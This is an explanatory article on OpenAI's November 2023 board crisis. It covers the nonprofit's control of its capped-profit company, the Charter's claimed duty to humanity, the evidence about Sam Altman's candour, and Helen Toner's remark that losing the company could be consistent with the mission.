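# The OpenAI Board's 2023 Claim That Its Duty Was to Humanity, Not the Company

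## How OpenAI was set up and whom its board served

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Days later, employees wrote a letter accusing the directors of telling managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The letter's text appears in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

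OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The directors who dismissed Altman sat on the board of a charity (the nonprofit) that controlled a for-profit business (the company), which was an unusual arrangement. In an ordinary business, a director who called the firm's destruction acceptable would be admitting to failing at the job.

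### The 2015 nonprofit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a research lab with no products and no owners. It announced that it would advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were its co-chairs. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments firm Stripe, was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning expert, led its research. The funders, including Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

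A nonprofit can earn money and pay salaries, but it has no shareholders and nobody may take its surplus as profit. OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., with the tax exemption that American law gives to charities. Their founding announcement contained an early version of the idea at the centre of the 2023 dispute. They wanted an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", which assumes that the two might some day conflict.

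### Why OpenAI added a company

Donations were far too small for what the founders wanted to do. OpenAI (2024) reported raising $137 million in cash from donors, less than a third of it from Musk, plus cloud-computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI published those figures while arguing for a new corporate structure and fighting Musk in court, so it had reason to stress the shortfall. Even so, the cash came to about a seventh of the sum the funders had announced in 2015.

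OpenAI needed money mainly for computing power, but also to pay researchers whom much richer firms wanted to hire. The founders had at first thought that progress would come mainly from the ideas of top researchers and that giant computers mattered less, but experience changed their minds. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the 2020 language model GPT-3 took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018. OpenAI said in its 2024 post that by 2019 it expected to need on the order of $10 billion to build AGI, roughly seventy times what donors had given in cash.

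Investors who put in billions generally expect a return, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake turned out to be worth $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. Each later investor negotiated a cap in advance, and OpenAI expected the multiples to fall.

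The 100-times cap was high. The first round raised over $100 million, so its investors could collect more than $10 billion before the nonprofit received any excess. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable businesses in the world, which is roughly what its founders thought AGI would make it. It gave the directors no guidance on what to do if the company was in trouble. For that case, investors had to look at who controlled the company and at the agreements they had signed.

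### Who controlled the company, and who paid for it

The 2019 announcement stated that the nonprofit's board would run the new company, OpenAI LP. The board's legal control was indirect. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions while the limited partners contribute money and take a share of the profits. The general partner was a small entity, OpenAI GP LLC, that the nonprofit owned outright. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, traced this chain from OpenAI's website and tax filings. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes it in plainer words.

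| Entity | Who made its decisions | Who had a financial share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | Its own board of directors | Nobody |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| OpenAI LP, a partnership that pooled stakes | OpenAI GP LLC, as general partner | The nonprofit, employees and investors |
| OpenAI Global, LLC, the operating company | OpenAI GP LLC, as manager | OpenAI LP (majority) and Microsoft (49%) |

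The nonprofit's board made all of the decisions for the partnership at the bottom of the chain, but the nonprofit may have been entitled to only a minority of the profits. Aprill and colleagues, who specialize in charity and tax law, could not find the nonprofit's exact share of the partnership, but they inferred from its tax return that it was 50 percent or less. They also give a practical reason for the careful structure, which is that a charity that goes into business with private investors can put its tax exemption at risk if it loses control of the venture.

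Microsoft was the investor with the most to lose. It put in $1 billion in 2019 and more in 2021. In January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a third, "multi-billion dollar" investment and said that the nonprofit still governed the company. By November Fortune (2023) put the total at $13 billion. In return Microsoft had 49 percent of the operating company and a central part in supplying its computers, but no seat on the board. Karen Brenner told Fortune that under this structure the directors could "essentially take decisions unilaterally". After the crisis Microsoft obtained only a nonvoting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

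OpenAI warned investors and employees of this in large purple boxes at the start of the agreements they signed. According to the warnings, which Aprill and colleagues reproduce, the duty to the mission and to the principles of OpenAI's Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and the company might never make one. OpenAI also warned investors in the operating company that they could lose their entire investment, and that it would be wise to view it "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play once AGI existed. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said investors and employees had agreed that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

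Investors often skim warnings of this sort, and buyers who thought they were making donations would not have valued the company at the $80 billion to $90 billion that the press reported in September 2023. What they expected was very different from what their contracts said. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) argued that private businesses ultimately owe a fiduciary duty to protect shareholders' investment, whatever the board technically controlled. That may well be right about who had power over OpenAI, but it is hard to reconcile with what the investors had agreed to in the purple boxes. OpenAI has also read the documents differently. In 2024, when it wanted to change its structure, it complained that the existing one did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". In 2025 it assured California's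 attorney general that investors had received clear notice of the mission's priority.

### The Charter's claim of a duty to humanity

The Charter to which those agreements referred is a short statement of principles. In it OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In the next sentence, it said it expected to need substantial resources and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. OpenAI seems to have written the duty down because it knew money was coming and worried that it would create such conflicts.

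index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* dates the Charter to 2018, and the announcement of March 2019 already cites it. That announcement went further than the Charter by making it the "primary fiduciary obligation" of OpenAI LP to advance the Charter's aims. Brockman and Sutskever, who began on opposite sides in November 2023, both signed it, and Altman was a director and chief executive when it came out. The directors who dismissed him therefore took their duty to humanity from documents that OpenAI had published more than four years earlier and shown to every investor, rather than inventing it to excuse the dismissal.

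It is less clear how far the founders meant the duty to reach. The 2019 announcement gives one concrete example of investors losing out, a merger with a like-minded organisation to avoid a dangerous race. The Charter contains a related promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Neither example involves a dispute over a chief executive. The Charter can also support either side of the later argument. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve the same outcome, so its own survival is not part of the goal. But it also wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and a ruined company could not meet that condition.

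### What a fiduciary duty is

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else, or for a set purpose, and to put that ahead of one's own interests. For example, a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance must invest it sensibly and may not lend it to herself. If she does, someone acting for the child can take her to court. The directors of an ordinary business owe comparable duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Shareholders who think the directors have failed them can vote them out, sell their shares or sue.

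The directors of a charity answer to nobody quite like that. Aprill and colleagues write that the duties of OpenAI's directors "run to the nonprofit entity in light of its charitable purposes". Because a purpose cannot monitor directors or sue them, the state does so on its behalf, chiefly through the attorney general, in OpenAI's case Delaware's and perhaps California's too. Aprill and colleagues thought that dismissed directors might also be able to bring a claim, and were unsure whether anybody else could.

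"Humanity" is therefore not a client in the legal sense, and the Charter's sentence states the legal duty loosely. Lawyers and campaigners also describe the duty in different ways. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose OpenAI's later restructuring, describes a special duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom it identifies as the public. Whether the duty is owed to the charity or to the public, directors may not put investors first. The difference can matter when the charity's main asset is in danger, because a duty to the charity itself seems to give directors more reason to preserve that asset than a duty to the public does.

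Answering to almost no one protected the board from investors who might want quick profits, as the founders intended. It also left the directors to decide for themselves what would be good for eight billion people, who had no way to correct them. *Non-profit motives*, an article published in the days after the dismissal, described the board as "answerable only to itself". That overlooks the attorneys general, but they take months or years to act, so the description was close to true over a single weekend in November.

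### The six directors

The board that held this power in November 2023 had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. All three had been there since the founding in 2015.

The other three directors were independent, with no job at OpenAI and no equity in it. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been chief technology officer of Facebook. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. D'Angelo and McCauley had been on the board since at least March 2019, when OpenAI published a list of its directors, and Toner joined later.

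In 2019 the board had eight members, five of them from outside. Three of those five, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, had left by November 2023. Just before Altman's removal, the board had six members, half of them independent. When OpenAI (2023) announced his departure on 17 November, it stated that a majority of the board was independent. This was true only of the four directors who remained once Altman and Brockman were off the board.

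OpenAI had also tried to keep financial interests from influencing the directors' decisions. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only those without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. According to *Non-profit motives*, the bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove board members. With six directors, that took four votes, so the three independent directors could not remove Altman unless a director who worked with him at OpenAI joined them.

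## The decision to dismiss Sam Altman

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever supplied the fourth vote that the three independent directors needed to dismiss Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left.

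In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors. Toner later called this a starting point for the decision, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. One of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. He answered with a 52-page memo, which on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

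Sutskever sent his memo criticising Altman only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as did several of the stories. Relying on her account, Sutskever wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour, and that Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. He checked neither claim. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has since said that the firm did not fire Altman but asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences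 he described. He told OpenAI's lawyer that it hadn't occurred to him, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so.

### The attempt to remove Toner

The directors also had evidence that did not come from Murati. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. She and her co-authors wrote that the launch of ChatGPT had pushed big technology companies to rush out AI products, and that Anthropic had avoided adding to the hype by holding back its own chatbot. Altman told Toner that she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it in public.

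The Wall Street Journal's *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* reports, citing unnamed people, that Altman then went to other directors one at a time and tried to persuade each of them that Toner should go. Some of them later compared notes and concluded that Altman had left one director with the false impression that another wanted Toner out.

Altman had some grounds for complaint about Toner's paper. Sutskever testified that he had found it a strange thing for a director of OpenAI to write, "not far from obviously inappropriate", and that at one point he had supported removing Toner or asking her to leave, so Altman did not invent all of the opposition to her. But the directors accused Altman of misrepresenting what they had told him about one another, and they could check this against their own memories, unlike most of the memo. The accusation also concerned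 their ability to supervise him, because without Toner, directors who worked at OpenAI would have held three of the five remaining seats.

Toner put this more bluntly in a 2024 podcast, quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to try to force her out, when they were already talking seriously about firing him.

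### What the board announced

On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman on a video call the next day, a few minutes before announcing it publicly.

The board announced that after "a deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. It said it no longer had confidence in him. Robison (2023) pointed out that afternoon that the board gave no example of what he had said or left out.

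Over the weekend the company told its employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. It blamed a "breakdown in communications between Sam Altman and the board" (Fortune, 2023), which sounds like a clash of personalities. On Sunday the board wrote that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". This was closer to what the directors have said since, but the board still gave no examples.

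### The sworn evidence about Altman's candour

Details of the decision came out slowly, some in Toner's 2024 podcast and most at the 2026 trial. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives her longer list, which includes manipulation of board processes and complaints that two senior managers had brought to the directors.

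Her best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, since she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her conclusion that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. According to an account on Slashdot, she first heard about the launch when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. The two versions differ on how she found out, but in both the news did not come from Altman. Zilis, then a director, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication.

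The complaint that Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT's launch is weak evidence of bad faith on its own, because OpenAI released it quietly as a research preview and nobody could have known how large it would become. The directors also accused Altman of presenting himself as an independent director without telling them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Both complaints are that he kept things from the board, which is not enough to support an accusation of lying.

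Murati gave the clearest example in a deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the deployment safety board, an internal body. When the lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review (Peters 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

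Sutskever's memo had included what appears to be the same episode, describing it as a lie about Kwon's opinion on GPT-4 Turbo. In his deposition, he admitted that he had no first-hand knowledge of it and didn't know whether the model had gone through review. Murati's testimony therefore gave the accusation first-hand support that the memo had lacked. Her testimony doesn't rule out a misunderstanding between two people about what a lawyer had advised, and she did not say that Altman had told the directors anything false on this point.

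McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior managers, as well as "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said the board was also hearing that others in the company had begun to copy his dishonesty, and she told jurors of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026).

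Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He also said he did not know of some of the specific accusations, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Nearly every witness had something at stake. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati now runs a competitor to OpenAI. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticised decision of their careers. Even so, people with different interests gave similar accounts of Altman. Sutskever and Murati both wanted him back within days of the dismissal and had no obvious reason afterwards to make him look worse. It seems likely that Altman often told different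 people different things and that the board often knew less than it should have. It is harder to establish whether he meant to deceive the directors.

### Why dishonesty could be a failure of the mission

Nobody has shown that OpenAI released a dangerous product because of anything Altman hid. The directors' case did not depend on that.

The argument for dismissing Altman was roughly that the board could not do its job if it could not believe him. The board existed to keep the company to its mission when commercial interests conflicted with it. Its outside directors had other jobs and, according to Toner, relied mainly on Altman for information about the company. To know when to step in, they had to hear about things like a skipped safety review or an undisclosed financial interest, which a chief executive under commercial pressure has reason to keep quiet. Without honest information, they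 would not know when they were failing. On this reasoning, a dishonest chief executive had already disabled the mission's main safeguard, even if no harm had followed. Toner told a podcast that being unable to believe Altman was "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board".

At the trial, Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer, who was paid $1,500 an hour, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. These facts were hypothetical, and according to Murati's evidence the model did get its review, if she was talking about the same model. But even if the review took place, a false statement about whether it was necessary would be enough to damage the board's oversight.

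Directors of any company need the truth from their chief executive, but the argument is stronger for OpenAI because little else could catch a mistake there. When an ordinary company's board is misled, its shareholders have a financial reason to investigate. OpenAI's investors had given up their say in how it was run, and the public, for whom the directors acted, had no way to examine the company.

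The board could have acted on its distrust of Altman without firing him, by reprimanding him, requiring other executives to report to it directly or hiring its own staff. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the problems were not severe enough to justify firing him, though he did not think the decision especially unreasonable. Toner defended the decision by saying that the directors had been trying to improve the flow of information and that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation". Better reporting helps much less with a chief executive who is trying to change who sits on the board than with one who is careless. The Toner affair therefore matters more to the case for dismissal than ChatGPT does, so it is awkward that the public evidence for it comes from the directors' side.

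### Whether the dismissal was about safety

Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the board had dismissed Altman over a lack of trust, not over safety. She said the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Many outsiders had assumed that safety was the reason. One popular theory was that the board thought Altman was selling AI products before the company had made them safe. Another, based on press reports of a project called Q*, was that a research breakthrough had alarmed the directors. Toner has rejected that theory.

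Other evidence fits her account less well. Some of Altman's alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews. Sutskever told a fellow director that he did not think Altman should have "his finger on the button". Field quoted texts that Murati sent Altman during the weekend after the dismissal, saying the directors didn't want his "hand on agi". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes people close to Altman who doubted whether he should be leading a transformative technology.

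These accounts are mostly compatible. The directors do not seem to have complained that a particular model was too dangerous to release, and in that sense safety was not the reason. But they cared so much about Altman's honesty because of what they expected him to control. McCauley said that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Directors who thought AGI was fifty years away might have tolerated a chief executive they distrusted for longer.

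Murati, who supplied most of the memo's evidence, is the exception. She called her criticism "completely management related" and said she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She apparently did not think the evidence showed a threat to the mission, or that Altman should go.

### How sure the directors had to be

The directors' loss of confidence in Altman was a sufficient reason to dismiss him. A board does not have to show that an accusation against a chief executive is more likely true than not, as a plaintiff in a civil case must, and it probably shouldn't have to. If the directors had thought there was a 40 percent chance that Altman was systematically deceiving them, they would have lost a civil case on those odds, but it would still have been reckless to leave him in charge of a technology that they considered a danger to humanity.

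The directors could say they had lost confidence in Altman based on their own doubts, but the announcement's phrase "not consistently candid" was a factual accusation, and they needed evidence that would hold up if he denied it. Their own conversations with him provided some. The memo was weaker evidence than it appeared, because several of its accusations rested on Murati alone. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand knowledge should prompt further investigation, though he had not changed his mind about the accusations.

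He also said the process was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience. This is at odds with the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement, though both descriptions are partly true. Toner said the directors had been considering the dismissal for more than a month. They appear to have spent most of that time deciding whether Altman could stay, and very little of it checking the memo or preparing for his reaction. A few interviews with the people the memo named would have taken a week or two and carried some risk of a leak.

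### Whether Altman was owed a hearing

The directors voted without hearing Altman's response to the accusations as a whole, because they believed he would use any warning to fight them. Toner said on the podcast that they had told almost nobody outside their legal team for that reason, and Sutskever had the same fear. The directors had recently concluded that Altman had misled them to push out a fellow director. Later events give some support to their fears. McCauley testified that within days they were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman was chief executive again by 22 November.

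This justifies keeping the deliberations secret, but not going straight from them to a final decision. With four votes the directors could probably have suspended Altman, told him the accusations and brought in an outside law firm on the same afternoon. He might have rallied the staff anyway, but they would have had to defend him against an investigation already under way. Instead the outside investigation began after he had returned, and by the time the lawyers confirmed a "breakdown in trust" (Fortune (2024) quotes the summary), the finding no longer affected who ran the company.

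A hearing would also have helped the directors. Some of the accusations depended on what Altman had understood and intended, and he was the obvious person to ask. If he had answered evasively, that would have strengthened their case. More than two years later, he could still tell a jury that he had not known of some of the accusations.

### What the board owed the public

The directors had much less reason for silence once Altman knew he had been dismissed, but some reasons remained. Much of their evidence came from executives who had complained in confidence and who, according to Toner, were afraid of him. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" that her complaints had been a significant factor in the decision. A detailed accusation could also have led to a lawsuit. Toner still declined to give specifics in December 2023, and she gave her first long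 interview on the subject only after the outside investigation had closed.

None of this explains why the board gave no examples. The directors themselves knew about the startup fund, ChatGPT and the conversations about Toner, and could have described any of them without exposing a source. They could also have offered the rest to the attorneys general in confidence.

The board's limited explanation is hard to square with its own argument. The directors dismissed Altman on the grounds that a board cannot oversee what its chief executive hides from it, then asked the public they were acting for to trust their judgement. The two cases are not quite the same, because Altman had to answer to the board and the board did not have to answer to the public in the same way. But having no supervisor seems to give directors more reason to explain themselves, and they explained less than an ordinary company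 would probably have had to tell its shareholders.

Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the dismissal. She wanted Altman to remain and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner thought Murati could have provided much of that justification herself. By Toner's account, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and she was waiting to see how events would turn out without realizing that her own support would have legitimized it.

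## The statement that losing the company could be consistent with the mission

Within hours of Altman's dismissal, executives warned the directors that OpenAI might not survive it. In one of these conversations, Toner replied that the end of the company would be consistent with the mission. Employees quoted the remark in their letter demanding that the board resign, and OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about it in his deposition almost two years later.

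### What Toner said and who heard it

The four main accounts of the remark are the employees' letter, Sutskever's testimony, The Wall Street Journal's December 2023 interview with Toner, and The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023). The Times article drew on three people who were on a video call with the directors.

| Account | Speaker | What prompted the remark | Wording |
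|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, printed by Neowin | The board | Not given | Allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" |
| The New York Times | Toner | Jason Kwon told the directors that they were endangering the company and violating their responsibilities | If the company was destroyed, that "could be consistent with its mission" (the reporters' paraphrase) |
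| The Wall Street Journal | Toner | A lawyer for OpenAI said that the dismissal could lead to the company's collapse | "That would actually be consistent with the mission" |
| Sutskever's deposition | Toner | Executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this was inconsistent with the mission | "Something to the effect of that it is consistent", but "even more directly than that" |

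The employees attributed the remark to the whole board, while the other accounts attribute it to Toner alone. If the employees meant that all four remaining directors agreed with the remark, they were probably wrong. Their letter addressed the board as "you", which included Sutskever, who had signed the letter and later testified that he disagreed with Toner. None of the four accounts mentions D'Angelo or McCauley supporting the remark or objecting to it. Executives who heard one director say it and heard no other director correct her could reasonably have taken it as the board's position.

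The employees also made the remark sound more deliberate, because "allowing the company to be destroyed" describes something the directors would choose to do. In the Journal's version, Toner was commenting on an outcome that somebody else had predicted. The press also varied the strength of the claim, from "would" in the Journal to "could" in the Times and "might" in Fortune (2023). "Would" is probably the most accurate, since Toner explained the remark to the Journal without disputing the quotation, and Sutskever, who was in the meeting, remembered something even blunter.

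The timing of her remark is less clear. The Times puts the exchange on the Friday, a few hours after the dismissal, while the Journal puts it during the "heated negotiations" that followed. She may have made the point more than once. The date affects how reasonable the remark was, because by Monday Microsoft had publicly offered to hire OpenAI's staff as a group, and nobody had made such an offer by Friday evening.

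### Toner's explanation

Toner told the Journal that she had been responding to an "intimidation tactic". The lawyer had warned her that she could be breaching her legal duties if the company fell apart. She said she was trying to convey that the mission does not, by definition, require OpenAI to continue to exist. She added that in this case "we all worked very hard to ensure the company could continue succeeding".

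The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* summarised her point slightly differently, as a claim about the for-profit arm rather than all of OpenAI. This would be a more modest claim, since a charity can outlive a business it owns. But the nonprofit would have had little left to work with, because the company employed the researchers and had raised nearly all the money.

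The directors' actions that week support her explanation. According to the Times, they thought OpenAI would be stronger without Altman. They appointed one interim chief executive and then another. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which Toner called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. Toner and other directors eventually resigned so that Altman could come back. If they had wanted the company to end, they could have stayed on the board and let the staff leave.

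Toner told the Journal that the mission did not depend on the company and that the directors were trying to save the company. Her explanation has a gap, because none of the accounts has her making the second point in the meeting, where it would have helped most. She may also have been too quick to treat the warning as a tactic. The lawyer may well have been trying to frighten the directors into resigning, but Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, thought the danger was real. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times.

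### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who repeat or attack Toner's remark may have any of three claims in mind:

- **Compatibility:** the mission could still succeed if the company ended.
- **Benefit in some circumstances:** there are situations in which the company's end would serve the mission better than its survival.
- **Benefit in November 2023:** the directors were in such a situation when Toner spoke.

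A charity that exists to wipe out a disease might own a vaccine factory. Closing the factory is compatible with the charity's purpose if other factories can make the vaccine, and would serve that purpose if the factory's vaccines were contaminated and its managers would not let inspectors in. Whether the charity should close it this winter depends on how bad the contamination is and how many people would go without a vaccine. Someone can agree that the purpose doesn't depend on the factory and still think that closing it this winter would be a terrible mistake.

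Sutskever took a similar position in his deposition. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the company's destruction would have been consistent with the mission, he said he "could imagine hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would be, but that at that point in time the answer was "definitely 'No' for me". He said he did not remember how he had reacted to Toner's remark at the time, so his testimony may partly reflect later thinking. But his signature on the employees' letter suggests that he had reached much the same view by the Monday.

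In her explanation, Toner claimed only that losing the company could be consistent with the mission. Whether that was enough to answer her critics depends on what they had said to her. As she understood the lawyer, he was claiming that the directors would breach their duties if the company collapsed, whatever their reasons. She could rebut such a general claim by pointing out that the mission did not require the company to survive. But in Sutskever's account, the executives argued that losing OpenAI would be bad for the mission, which sounds like a judgement about the situation they were in. To answer that, Toner would have needed to argue that a collapse that week would not harm the mission, or that the executives were wrong to expect a collapse.

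According to the Journal, the reply startled some of the executives in the room. They had good reason to interpret it in its strongest sense. If someone warned a surgeon that an operation might kill the patient, and the surgeon replied that the death would be consistent with the hospital's values, nobody would take that as just a remark about the hospital's values.

### From the mission to the end of the company

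There is a serious argument behind the claim that directors might have to accept the company's end. It has five premises:

1. The nonprofit exists so that AGI benefits all of humanity.
2. The company is a means to that purpose, and its survival is not part of the purpose.
3. A means is worth keeping only if keeping it serves the purpose at least as well as losing it would.
4. There could be circumstances in which losing the company would serve the purpose better.
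5. The directors' first duty is to the purpose.

It follows that in such circumstances the directors should accept the loss of the company, even if they could prevent it.

OpenAI's documents supply the premises about the purpose and the directors' duty. They also support treating the company as a means, since the nonprofit created it in 2019 to raise money and the Charter allows for others to achieve the mission. For ordinary businesses, *The Nature of Fiduciary Duties Owed to Limited Life Corporations* (Business Law Today, 2023) describes a court's reasoning that directors must by default aim for a corporation's greatest value over an unlimited future, but need not keep it going forever. They can sell or dissolve it if they decide it has stopped growing. Although OpenAI's directors had to consider what was best for humanity rather than for the corporation's value, in both cases the organisation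 may end if that better serves its purpose.

The premise that such circumstances could arise is also hard to deny. Suppose the company was about to release a model, and the directors had strong evidence that it would help people make a biological weapon. Suppose too that the executives refused to stop, and that the board could block the release only by dismissing them and losing most of the staff. A board with a duty to humanity should presumably do so. Sutskever may have had this sort of extreme case in mind.

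The premise about when a means is worth keeping is true as stated, but it is easy to underestimate how much an organisation contributes to its purpose. OpenAI had taken eight years to build, and nobody could put it back together if the directors turned out to be wrong. During the crisis, Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that history might judge the directors to have been good stewards of the mission, but that they had "failed entirely" as stewards of OpenAI as an institution. If the company is only a means, the second duty depends on the first. The directors had to look after the institution only as far as the mission needed it, though the mission needed it a good deal.

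*OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (Skeet, 2023) defended the directors. Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, wrote that nonprofit boards hold their institutions in trust for the community they serve, which in this case was all of humanity. But she pointed out that OpenAI described itself as a research and deployment company, and that it could do neither research nor deployment if most of its staff quit or its funding ran short.

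A collapse also differs from a decision to halt work. Less than two months before the dismissal, Newton had asked Toner on stage whether she would really halt OpenAI's work on AGI and move its employees to other projects. He admitted that his poor wording made it sound like a question about closing the company, and she did not answer directly. If a board halts a project and the staff accept it, the researchers, models and computers stay under the charity's control. If the company collapses, the board has no say in what its former employees do next. The argument from the mission therefore supports a halt much more easily than a collapse. To use it to justify a collapse, a director has to show that the world would be safer with the same people working somewhere else.

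The five premises do not establish that OpenAI's end would have been good in November 2023. To reach that conclusion, the directors would also have had to make factual predictions about who would hire the staff, what the staff would build there and how carefully they would build it.

### Where the staff would have gone

Many of the employees seemed likely to go to Microsoft. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone in a new subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had no duty to humanity written into its purpose, and Skeet thought it was the "most clear-eyed" party in the affair about whose interests it had to protect, namely its own. If the staff had moved there together, they could have kept building similar systems under the same leader, without a charity's board above them.

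Some employees who shared the directors' worries drew this conclusion at the time. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for superhuman AI at OpenAI, signed the letter calling for Altman's return. According to Sarkari Forms, she told the jury in 2026 that she signed only because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to be devoted to safety. Toner would presumably have hoped for the support of employees like Campbell, but the prospect of the company's collapse led Campbell to support Altman's return.

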